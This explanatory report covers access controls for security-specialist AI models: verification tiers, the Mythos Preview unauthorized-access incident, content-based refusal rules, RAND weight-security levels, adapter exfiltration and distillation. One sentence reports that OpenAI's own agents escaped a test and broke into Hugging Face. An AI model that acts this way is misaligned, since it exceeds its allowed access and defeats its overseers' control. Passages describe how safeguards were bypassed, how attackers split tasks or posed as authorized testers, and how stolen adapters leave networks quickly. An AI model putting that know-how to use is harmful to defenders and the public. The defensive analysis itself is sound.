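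The argument is weaker for the flaws themselves. Anthropic intends the service for code that the customer owns, but anyone can download open-source code. A dishonest customer could try to scan it and take the findings to a different model. A detailed finding from Claude Security could give that model much the same starting material as the open-weight model MiMo had in the CyberDualEval experiment. MiMo wrote working exploits for most of the known flaws that were easiest to weaponise. Withholding Mythos 5's help with exploits protects less when other models can write them.

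Security companies can offer their own services on similar terms. Anthropic uses three categories:

- In a managed service, the company's own staff use Claude to work on a customer's systems. The customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report or repaired code.
- In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output.
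- An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, such as one that lets them write their own instructions to Claude.

When Anthropic introduced the tiers in October, it accepted applications only for managed services. It now also accepts constrained products that do defensive work and have data retention turned on, but not yet unconstrained ones. Each service or product needs its own application. The applicant must describe who uses it and how, provide a security contact and name a senior officer who takes responsibility.

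In a managed service, the security company's staff have direct access to the model, and a hospital can benefit from it without employing anyone who can prompt it. If the security company has ten trained testers and a thousand clients, Anthropic has to worry about ten people with direct access instead of staff at a thousand organisations. But an intruder who took over one tester's account might gain access to both a permissive model and information about many clients' networks.

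OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak customers to pass their access on to clients or build it into products. Companies that want to do either must join a separate partner program, where OpenAI helps them build and test the product, including its safeguards.

### Who should choose the defenders

OpenAI defends its approach partly on moral grounds. In April, the company said it did not think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use clear, objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and planned to automate more of the process over time. Under such criteria, a small charity that could prove its identity would have the same chance of getting access as a large company with contacts at OpenAI.

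Anthropic chose the early Glasswing participants itself, the kind of central decision OpenAI objected to. This was defensible while Mythos Preview was new. Anthropic said at the time that it did not have safeguards robust enough for general release and knew of no other developer that did. There were few places, and giving them to the owners of widely used software probably protected more people than open applications would have.

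But choosing who gets access also gives the developer power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure. Now, if Anthropic approves one company before its rival and that company's product can find flaws the rival's can't, it may beat a product that is otherwise better. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell freely.

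Companies already use approval as a selling point. In August, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that the security company ArmorCode had gained verified access to Anthropic's "most advanced" models. The Cyber Verification Program covered only Opus and Sonnet at the time, but a customer comparing security products could easily have thought that ArmorCode had access to Mythos.

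OpenAI's own criteria are not fully objective either, because besides identity and risk they include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". If an individual fails verification, support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Withholding those details makes it harder for impostors to learn what to fake, but it also leaves honest applicants unsure what to correct.

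Anthropic now publishes a fairly precise list of evidence for Red Team Access. A new company can qualify by finding a vulnerability and getting public credit for it, so qualifying does not depend only on age and size. Other decisions depend more on judgement. In an earlier October version of *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. These are real risks that no certificate can rule out. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, which gives that government a say in which foreign companies get the fewest restrictions.

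The developers also choose which countries get access. Daybreak is not available in every region. In September, OpenAI offered it to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. There is a strong case for helping Ukraine defend its hospitals and power supply against Russian attacks, but the offer is also a foreign policy decision that a private company announced.

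Money also affects who can benefit. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists local governments, community banks, nonprofit organisations and open-source maintainers among those who can register for help over six months. Anthropic has a smaller fund of $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Subsidies can bring in defenders who could not otherwise use these models, but each developer still decides who receives them.

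Fully automatic approval would reduce this power, but it would make other mistakes. An automated system can confirm that a passport is genuine, but it can't easily determine whether the owner intends to attack someone. Strict rules also exclude good researchers. Neither company lets individuals apply for its main offensive testing tier, even though independent researchers find serious flaws and may have no employer to apply on their behalf.

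It may be most reasonable to automate access to ordinary defensive work, where a mistaken rejection leaves someone unprotected and a mistaken approval gives away less than it would for exploit work. Human reviewers could then concentrate on the few applicants who want help with exploits. Both programs are moving roughly in this direction. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days with stronger evidence, but it also judges the new application, so an independent appeal would do more to answer the criticism.

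## How access controls fail

Anthropic hand-picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview, but an unapproved group gained access on the day of the announcement. The group came in through a contractor, so it did not have to get past Anthropic's vetting.

### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that it had access.

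The group's members met on Discord, a chat service, where they collected information about unreleased AI models. One worked for a contractor that, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), evaluates Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group used this member's access and guessed where Anthropic had put the model online. It based the guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds that the group reportedly used accounts and API keys that vendors shared.

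The server should check whether the account behind each request has permission to use a restricted model, so that guessing the model's address is not enough to open it. Whatever check Anthropic had in place evidently accepted a contractor's credentials.

The group seems to have done nothing harmful. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says that the group built simple websites to try the model out. Curiosity was one reason for this restraint, but the members also avoided security work so that Anthropic would not notice them and cut them off, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Bloomberg's source said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

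Anthropic at first confirmed much less, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). The company said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. It did not confirm the guessed address or what the group had done with the model.

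Anthropic gave a fuller account in a later Risk Report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that several people working for companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used to access models unrelated to their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for roughly two. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

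The model, the month and a vendor's involvement match Bloomberg's story, so this is almost certainly the same incident. The Risk Report also supports the claim that the group used more than one model. The claim that the group only built harmless websites is still based mainly on what its members showed and told Bloomberg.

Anthropic responded quickly, in ninety minutes, but only after someone alerted it. Monitoring for cyberattacks will probably miss someone building a website. A simpler check for contractors using models their jobs don't require would have been more likely to catch this group. The contractors' access to Mythos Preview also lacked the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, so an intruder with worse intentions would have faced fewer safeguards.

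A more serious breach may have occurred, but the public evidence for it is thin. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the US government imposed its June export controls partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group this was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter when they discussed the controls.

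### How access reaches the wrong people

The April incident combined two kinds of failure because insiders obtained a credential they should not have had. The table lists both kinds and three others.

| Failure | Main controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a login or an API key | Physical security keys, and API keys that expire quickly | The thief can use the access until it expires or someone notices |
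| An insider misuses access | Background checks, and permission only for the models a job requires | An employee can use permitted access for a second purpose |
| An approved firm passes its access on | Contract terms, limits on the number of users, and approved networks | The firm can make requests on an outsider's behalf |
| An applicant uses a false identity | Government ID, live selfies and business records | A real person or company can hide what it plans to do |
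| A user presents an attack as authorised work | Classifiers, proof of control over the target, and monitoring | A real test and a real attack can look the same |

Physical security keys would probably not have prevented the April incident. They protect sign-ins by people, but software uses an API key with nobody present. Short expiry dates help more, but an insider who can obtain one key may be able to obtain the next. It is better to give each key access to as few models as possible, so that a key for labelling data doesn't also work on a restricted security model.

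Vendors need the same scrutiny as customers. According to The Next Web, the incident exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and a vendor's controls. Anthropic now requires background checks and named teams from the penetration testers it approves, but these requirements offer little protection if a contractor elsewhere can reach the same model with fewer checks.

When an approved firm passes its access to someone else, the developer sees only a valid account. The best-documented reselling involves ordinary accounts, such as the premium subscriptions that US agencies say Chinese companies bought in bulk. A firm with a verified account has more to lose, because the developer knows its legal name and can ban it. That should deter an established security company more than one created to resell access.

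False identities were easy to create when an account needed little more than an email address and a payment card. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of them to copy Claude. Few groups could produce that many convincing passports and live faces for identity checks, but a government can issue genuine passports to its own agents and register a genuine company.

An attacker who passes every identity check still has to get the model to help. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. The group had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Developers could ask for proof that a customer controls the target, much as Anthropic already makes customers prove control of their cloud accounts. This check would work well for a company testing its own servers but badly for research on open-source software, which anyone,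 attacker or defender, may download and study.

### How the risk grows with the number of users

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was not surprised by the April incident. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Lindner thought thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, and that each addition made a leak more likely. By June, about 200 organisations had access, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

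The risk of a compromise grows with the number of users. Suppose each user has a 0.2% chance per year of losing control of their access, independently of the others. The chance that all N users keep control for the year is 0.998^N, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.998^N.

| Users | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Average number of compromises |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
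| 200 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 2 |
| 5,000 | Over 99.99% | 10 |

The 0.2% is illustrative, not measured, and the real chance will vary a great deal between a careful bank and a careless contractor. Even so, counting organisations is misleading because each can have many users. Fifty organisations with 100 users each have 5,000 users in total, so the relevant row is the last one.

Better security lets a developer admit more people at the same risk. If security keys and other controls cut each user's yearly chance of being compromised to 0.02%, the chance of at least one compromise among 1,000 users falls from 86% to 18%. With 10,000 users, it returns to 86%. A developer that wants to serve hundreds of thousands of defenders should therefore expect some accounts to be compromised every year, and plan for it.

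Users' risks are linked. Suppose that 1,000 users all sign in through one company, and that the only danger is a 0.2% yearly chance of that company's system failing. The chance of any compromise is then 0.2% a year, but a failure would expose all 1,000 accounts at once. The average is still two compromised accounts a year, but the compromises happen all together in a rare failure instead of a few at a time.

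More often, a shared weakness adds to the individual ones. If 50 users each have the 0.2% risk and the developer's vendor has a 5% yearly chance of letting an intruder in, the chance of at least one compromise rises from 9.5% to about 14%. In the April incident, the shared weakness was a vendor, and Anthropic would not have made it any safer by halving the number of approved defenders.

The formula also treats a compromise that lasts ten minutes the same as one that lasts a year. If intruders take over two accounts a year and keep each for two weeks, they get 28 days of use. If the developer closes each account 90 minutes after the intrusion begins, the intruders get three hours. GPT-6.2 Astra needed hours to take over the UK's hardest simulated network, so a response that fast could interrupt a similar attack. But the intruders would keep anything the model had already produced, and one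 good exploit may be enough.

Anthropic's 90-minute response in April began only when it received a tip, after about two weeks of unauthorised use. Automated monitoring is meant to shorten the time before such misuse is detected. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports that Anthropic designed its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to allow this monitoring even under zero data retention.

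### What patches and findings give away

An output-only service avoids some of these problems because someone who takes over a customer's account still can't give the model instructions, but the service's results can also help an attacker.

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was. Attackers did this long before AI, but it took them longer. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, argues that AI is shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. An attacker can use any model good enough to understand the patch, even without access to the model that wrote it.

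How much a patch reveals about the flaw it fixes depends on how the software reaches its users. A company that runs a website on its own servers can replace the faulty version everywhere before outsiders see any change. An open-source project usually publishes its code changes for anyone to read, while a hospital that uses the software may need weeks to install the new version on all its machines. The maintainers can delay explaining the flaw, but they can't hide the change. Faster installation is therefore a better remedy than secrecy, although some equipment can't restart without interrupting a patient's care.

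A list of unpatched flaws is even more valuable, because defenders have no fix to install. In *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, Constantin (2026) reports a US official's statement that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test. A foreign intelligence service that stole the resulting report would not need Mythos, because it would already have the flaws, and finding them was the part of the work that depended most on the model's skill. Its own experts could do the rest.

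Attackers may find it easier to steal from a customer than from the developer. If a company protects its Mythos account with a physical key but leaves the findings in a widely shared folder, an attacker could steal them without getting into the account.

Keeping findings secret can also leave other organisations exposed, because two hospitals may run the same faulty software. For this reason, US representative Josh Gottheimer asked Anthropic to cancel terms in Project Glasswing's confidentiality agreement that stopped participants from sharing information about vulnerabilities with other trusted organisations. His office welcomed the company's response in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. Sharing lets more defenders protect themselves, but each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. For a flaw in widely used software, it usually makes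 sense to first tell the people who can write the patch, then tell everyone else once it is ready.

Banks, phone makers and governments can take years to replace a widely used method of encryption, so a description of a serious weakness in it could remain useful to an attacker for a long time. A skilled mathematician who read the description might need no further help from a model. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography that they had restricted access to their own findings. Their models had found weaknesses that the companies reported to the US government and say pose no immediate threat to the public.

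The two companies also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on cryptography. Without these, a customer might get a model to find the same weakness again, and restricting access to the original finding would achieve little. The safeguards don't cover other developers' models or human mathematicians, so the restriction is probably more useful for allowing time for a repair than for keeping the weakness secret permanently.

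### Judging a request by its content

When nothing about a user's identity suggests misuse, the developer has to decide from the request itself, and this can fail badly. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test in which three frontier models received two versions of a request to copy files that seemed to contain passwords and then delete the activity logs. Both versions asked for the same actions, but only one had an introduction that made the malicious purpose explicit. All three models refused that version and complied with the other.

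A model should certainly refuse someone who announces a crime. But an attacker can simply leave the announcement out, so a rule that depends on stated purpose mostly stops careless people. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the testing firm Irregular, therefore propose ignoring what users say about their purpose and rating the technical substance of each request in five ways:

| Dimension | What it measures | Range |
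|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None to nearly all |
| Offensive Risk | The likely harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise that the answer would contain | Novice to an expert with over ten years' experience |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security | Negligible to essential |
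| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users ask for this | Almost never to routinely |

In their examples, the first rating, which measures how much the model contributes to an attack, rises as the user asks for more. A model asked to check private code for simple programming errors contributes nothing. It contributes a little if the user asks it to look for common vulnerabilities, and the main technical work if the user asks for exploits as well. If the user also asks it to find and attack targets, the model would do almost everything.

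The researchers use the ratings to compare a request's danger with its defensive value. They judge danger from a single answer, because a small number of capable attackers cause much of the total harm and one answer can help them a great deal. They judge defensive value across all users, because the benefits come from many people doing routine work. A refusal that inconveniences one researcher a year therefore does much less harm than one that blocks a daily task at thousands of companies.

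For the request about passwords, experts rated the contribution as meaningful, the risk as moderate and the defensive benefit as limited. They also thought honest users would rarely ask for it. The strictest policy in the paper allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse both versions. A developer that accepts more risk could use all five ratings and allow more requests.

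The framework can also separate requests that standard lists of attack methods treat as the same. For example, one request asks how to make software start automatically on a Windows computer, and another asks how to do it on a particular brand of network device. Administrators do this quite often on Windows, and antivirus software is likely to catch abuse of it. Doing it on the network device is rarer, takes more expertise and affects equipment that is harder to monitor. The experts rated the network device request as riskier, and such a rating seems a better basis for a decision than a rule about the whole topic.

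A policy based only on the words of a request is more consistent than asking for reasons, but it can't use information that the request doesn't contain. If a penetration tester and a criminal send the same words about the same kind of server, the policy must help both or refuse both. Most of the closed models in CyberDualEval refused both when the request was for a proof of concept.

Linder and colleagues suggest combining their ratings with identity checks, so that a developer could set a different limit for each level of verification. The tiers Anthropic introduced in October take a similar approach. Linder and colleagues also point out that a model can give a partial answer, or explain how to do something without doing it.

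Applying the framework to millions of requests would need an automatic system, which the paper does not provide. Even experienced people disagreed about some ratings, such as how much expertise a task required. They based their frequency ratings mainly on personal experience, which Linder and colleagues say developers should replace with real data.

A more serious weakness is that the framework rates one request at a time. GTG-1002 divided its campaign into small tasks, many of which would have looked harmless alone. Linder and colleagues say that such cases need additional controls that assess requests together. Even those can fail if an attacker spreads the work over several accounts or does part of it with an open-weight model, because each account then shows only a fragment of the work.

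## Stealing the weights of a specialist model

When Anthropic learned in April 2026 that contractors were using Claude Mythos Preview without permission, it contained the problem within 90 minutes because the model was still running on machines Anthropic controlled. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could have closed the route they used but could not have taken back the copy.

### What a thief gets, and still needs

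A developer can't use logs, classifiers or account bans against a thief who runs a stolen model on their own hardware. The developer may not even know about the theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

RAND counts one, possibly two, irreversible leaks of a leading model's weights, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither model was a defensive specialist, but the leaks show that a developer can't recall weights once they are out.

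According to RAND, a thief who wants to use stolen weights also needs the model's architecture (the design that determines how the weights fit together) and the computing power to run the model. The architecture is probably the smaller obstacle, because many employees have to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

Computing power is a bigger obstacle for an individual than for a government. The weights of a frontier model can be a terabyte or more, which is too much for one AI chip, so the thief has to buy or rent several and link them. Running the model is then fairly cheap, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens as RAND estimated in 2024. Claude Opus 4.8 used about 250,000 tokens in an average CyberDualEval attempt before a filter stopped it, which would cost about $1.25 at that price. Newer models may cost more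 to run, but a well-funded criminal group could still afford many attempts.

The thief also needs software that runs the model across the chips and returns its answers. Free programs do this for common architectures, but someone may have to adapt them to an unpublished one. Long attacks also require software that lets the model run commands and keep track of its progress. A thief who has to build this software from scratch may at first get much worse results than the developer got in its own tests.

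Stolen weights also don't include the knowledge a developer would use to make the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is harder to secure than weights, because it is spread across code, documents and people, and someone can reveal part of it in a short conversation. A thief who had both could improve the model, which would otherwise become outdated.

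### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to attack a model's weights. These include cracking passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

RAND then defined five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably withstand. For each level, it described a set of minimum protections that includes those of every lower level.

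| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs and basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage of weights only on servers, and tracking of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
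| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

A developer can have excellent protection against hackers and still lose the weights to a bribed employee, so its security level depends on its weakest point. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

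The requirements for the upper levels are also much less certain than those for the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 protections would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements.

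RAND based the levels on what attackers could do in 2024, and AI has since made some attacks easier. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with 22 challenges on the kinds of software it uses to contain its own models. It reports that Astra broke 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. Astra's 10 included one of three programs that control what traffic may leave a network. OpenAI doesn't rely on this software alone, so the result doesn't mean that Astra could steal its own weights. But a criminal group with a model this good might manage attacks that RAND expected only from states. A developer that built its defences to the 2024 description of SL3 may therefore be less safe than SL3 is meant to be.

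### Where the developers say they stand

AI companies don't publish their current security levels, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. So outsiders have to judge from the measures companies describe and the goals they set. The talk also says that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common.

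OpenAI strengthened its protections shortly before it released Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls, including better protection and encryption of weights, and a pause on any work with Astra that did not yet meet them. Eleven days later, a significant amount of work was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that day, requires the strictest safeguards for work involving "Astra or cyber models", which covers security specialists as well as the general model.

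OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A long training run can produce many of them, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. An intruder who copies an encrypted checkpoint also needs the key to use it.

Encrypting stored files doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the chips need the decrypted numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit. RAND also wants developers at SL4 to protect weights in use through confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data even from the people who run the machine. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as an important next step, but the technology was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

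OpenAI also isolated its research systems so that an intruder who takes over one program would need another break-in to reach the internet or other internal networks. It did this mainly because its own agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, but the barriers would also obstruct anyone trying to send weights out. They offer less protection against an employee who already has access. To address that risk, OpenAI requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights, keeps detailed logs and looks for unusual behaviour by staff.

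According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its systems, and kept some larger runs on hold for longer. A company is unlikely to accept such expensive delays just for show, but an outsider can't judge from them whether the new defences would stop a foreign intelligence agency.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in May 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but can't promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. It wants to complete most of a list of improvements to its internal security by July 2027. To speed up that work, it postponed the first deadline for its more experimental security research from May to September 2026.

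The ideas Anthropic was studying included an isolated network, which RAND requires for SL5, the level of protection it recommends against the strongest attackers. After early discussions, Anthropic doubted that an isolated network would be feasible within one to two years, by which time it thinks powerful AI may exist. If it is right on both counts, Anthropic may have to protect much more capable models without this central part of SL5.

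Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company manages risks from its models. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the policy's security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Earlier, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, which makes them the people who could steal a model most easily.

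The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, reversed this. Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats, and the company recommends that the rest of the industry do the same, even against chief executives. Its recommendations for the industry also include SL4, but this doesn't show that Anthropic has reached that level.

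Anthropic said in 2024 that its plans for catching insiders and intruders included replacing permanent access to model weights with temporary access that a colleague must approve, and planting fake weights in its systems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to copy the fake weights, so an attempt to copy them is strong evidence of theft.

Google's position is harder to determine. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 developers' policies, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), and lists the security of model weights as a shared element. Google's framework uses RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each dangerous ability. These recommendations show what Google thinks a model would need, but not what level its data centres have reached.

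Few outsiders have tested any of this in public. Independent auditors check OpenAI against two common standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and the company hires people to attack its systems. The audits can confirm that a company has sensible controls and follows them, but thousands of ordinary companies pass the same audits and could not stop a state from breaking in. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes with some disappointment that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

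Developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, because those details would help a thief plan. A developer could still let a trusted outsider test its defences and publish only the resulting security level. Until more developers do this, customers and governments have little basis for judging which company's specialist model would be hardest to steal.

### Why specialists can be harder to guard

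A developer that trains a separate specialist has more weights to protect. These include the finished model, the checkpoints from the extra training and perhaps several rejected versions. A rejected version might be less restrained than the one the developer released.

Some of the most dangerous versions of a model are never sold. To measure what Astra could do in biology, OpenAI made a "helpful-only" version, which answers dangerous requests that the normal model refuses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also tested a version like this. Testers need such versions because they learn little about a model's ability when it refuses to answer. But a thief who stole the helpful-only version would not have to remove the refusals, so it needs at least as much protection as the products customers use, even though only a few people work with it.

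Selling a model through several cloud companies also adds places from which someone could steal it. Customers can buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When a model runs in another company's data centre, a copy of its weights has to be there, so protecting them also depends on that company's security and staff. RAND warns that an extra, less secure copy can defeat otherwise thorough protection.

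A restricted specialist with a few hundred customers could run in one or two data centres, while a public model may need many to serve millions of people. The specialist's developer could then spend more on guarding each site. Anthropic's Mythos 5 doesn't have this advantage, because the same weights are also in every data centre that runs the widely sold Fable 5.

Some defenders may want a copy of the model on their own premises. An agency that works on a classified network can't send its code to an outside service, and a power company may not want its control systems connected to the internet. RAND treats such an installation as a separate environment with its own security needs. An isolated government network might protect the weights better than a commercial data centre. But the developer would lose its logs and its ability to shut the model off, and would have to trust the customer to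 watch its own staff.

Confidential computing could restore some of that control. The developer could supply encrypted weights that the customer's hardware can decrypt only with a key that expires unless the developer renews it. Renewal would be awkward on an isolated network, because someone would have to bring in the new key by hand. An agency that depends on the model in an emergency might also refuse to let a private company switch it off.

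### How small a specialist can be

A frontier model's size gives it some protection against theft, because a large transfer takes time and is easier to notice. But the part that distinguishes a specialist from the general model it was built on can be very small.

A model's weights are mostly arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number, which produces a new set of weights as large as the original. A low-rank adapter leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a correction to it:

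W' = W + BA

Here W' is the matrix that the specialist uses, and B and A are much smaller matrices. Suppose W has 16,384 rows and columns, so it contains about 268 million numbers. If B has 16,384 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 16,384 columns, then multiplying them gives a correction with the same shape as W. The adapter's rank is 16. Together, B and A contain 2 × 16 × 16,384 = 524,288 numbers, about 0.2% as many as W.

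The correction has to be the product of two thin matrices, which limits the changes it can make. In practice, such a correction is often enough to change how a model behaves or improve it at a narrow task, since W already contains most of the knowledge. Adapters also take less compute to train, which helps developers but also helps thieves who want to alter a stolen model.

If the same proportion held throughout a model with one terabyte of weights, its adapter would take up about 2 GB. The following table shows how long each would take to leave a network at three speeds:

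| | 1 GB an hour | 10 GB an hour | 100 GB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights (1 TB) | 42 days | 4 days | 10 hours |
| Adapter (2 GB) | 2 hours | 12 minutes | About 1 minute |

The figures are illustrative. Developers do not publish how they store their specialist models, and GPT-6 Cyber could be an adapter, a complete new set of weights or something in between.

At the slowest speed, a developer that notices the leak after a week has lost about 168 GB of the full model, or 17%. An incomplete set of weights generally won't work, so the thief may have gained almost nothing. But the thief would have the whole adapter by the end of the first morning, and even a developer that responded in an hour would have lost half of it.

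The adapter is useless without its base model. Adding an adapter made for Astra to a different model would produce nonsense, even if the matrices had the same shape. If the base is secret, the developer should therefore worry most about protecting it. A thief who already has the base could gain another specialist within hours by stealing a new adapter, and a limit on outgoing data would do little to prevent this.

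A security company might instead build its specialist as an adapter on an open-weight model. Anyone can download the base model, so a thief only needs to steal the 2 GB adapter, and the size of the full model doesn't make the theft harder. Such a company may also have far less money for security than OpenAI.

RAND's experts disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Some thought such limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive. The answer probably depends on the model. At roughly four characters per token, 1 GB is about 250 million tokens of plain text. A popular chatbot may need to send much more than that every hour, but a specialist with a few hundred customers might not, so its developer could set a tighter limit. No limit on network traffic would stop someone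 from carrying a drive out of the building, so RAND's higher security levels also include guards, searches and bans on personal devices.

### Distillation as partial theft

An attacker who can't copy a specialist's weights may still copy some of its skill through distillation. The attacker sends the specialist many requests and saves each one with its answer. They then fine-tune their own model, often called the student, to give similar answers to the same requests. If this works, the student also does better on similar requests it wasn't trained on.

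RAND lists distillation separately from model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the actual weights from a model's answers. Its experts agreed that the feasibility of both was very uncertain. Since then, AI companies have commonly accused one another of distillation, with 2026 cases involving DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers abuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026. Most of its cases involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but one case of illicit distillation involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

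Mythos would answer many of the exploit requests that Fable's classifiers block, but a student model trained on those answers would gain only some of the specialist's abilities. The student learns only from the tasks the imitator asked about, while stolen weights contain everything the specialist learned. If the developer hides the specialist's full reasoning, the answers show which command worked but not why the specialist chose it or what it considered first. That may be enough to explain a familiar kind of flaw but is less likely to be enough for a long intrusion, where the model has to recover from its own mistakes on an unfamiliar network. A small student may also be unable to learn everything in the answers. The specialist's refusals are even less likely to transfer, since an imitator has no reason to keep them in the training data.

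Security skills are probably easier to distil than biological ones, because an imitator can check the answers quickly. The imitator can run each proof of concept and train only on those that crash the program. Checking a biological design may take weeks in a laboratory, and someone who skips the check will teach the student model the specialist's errors along with its knowledge.

Verified access makes large-scale copying much harder. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A firm with Anthropic's Red Team Access can have at most 75 users. Each would need more than 200,000 exchanges to collect as much data, which would be very hard to pass off as ordinary penetration testing. RAND also recommends limiting how many requests a customer can make with the same credentials.

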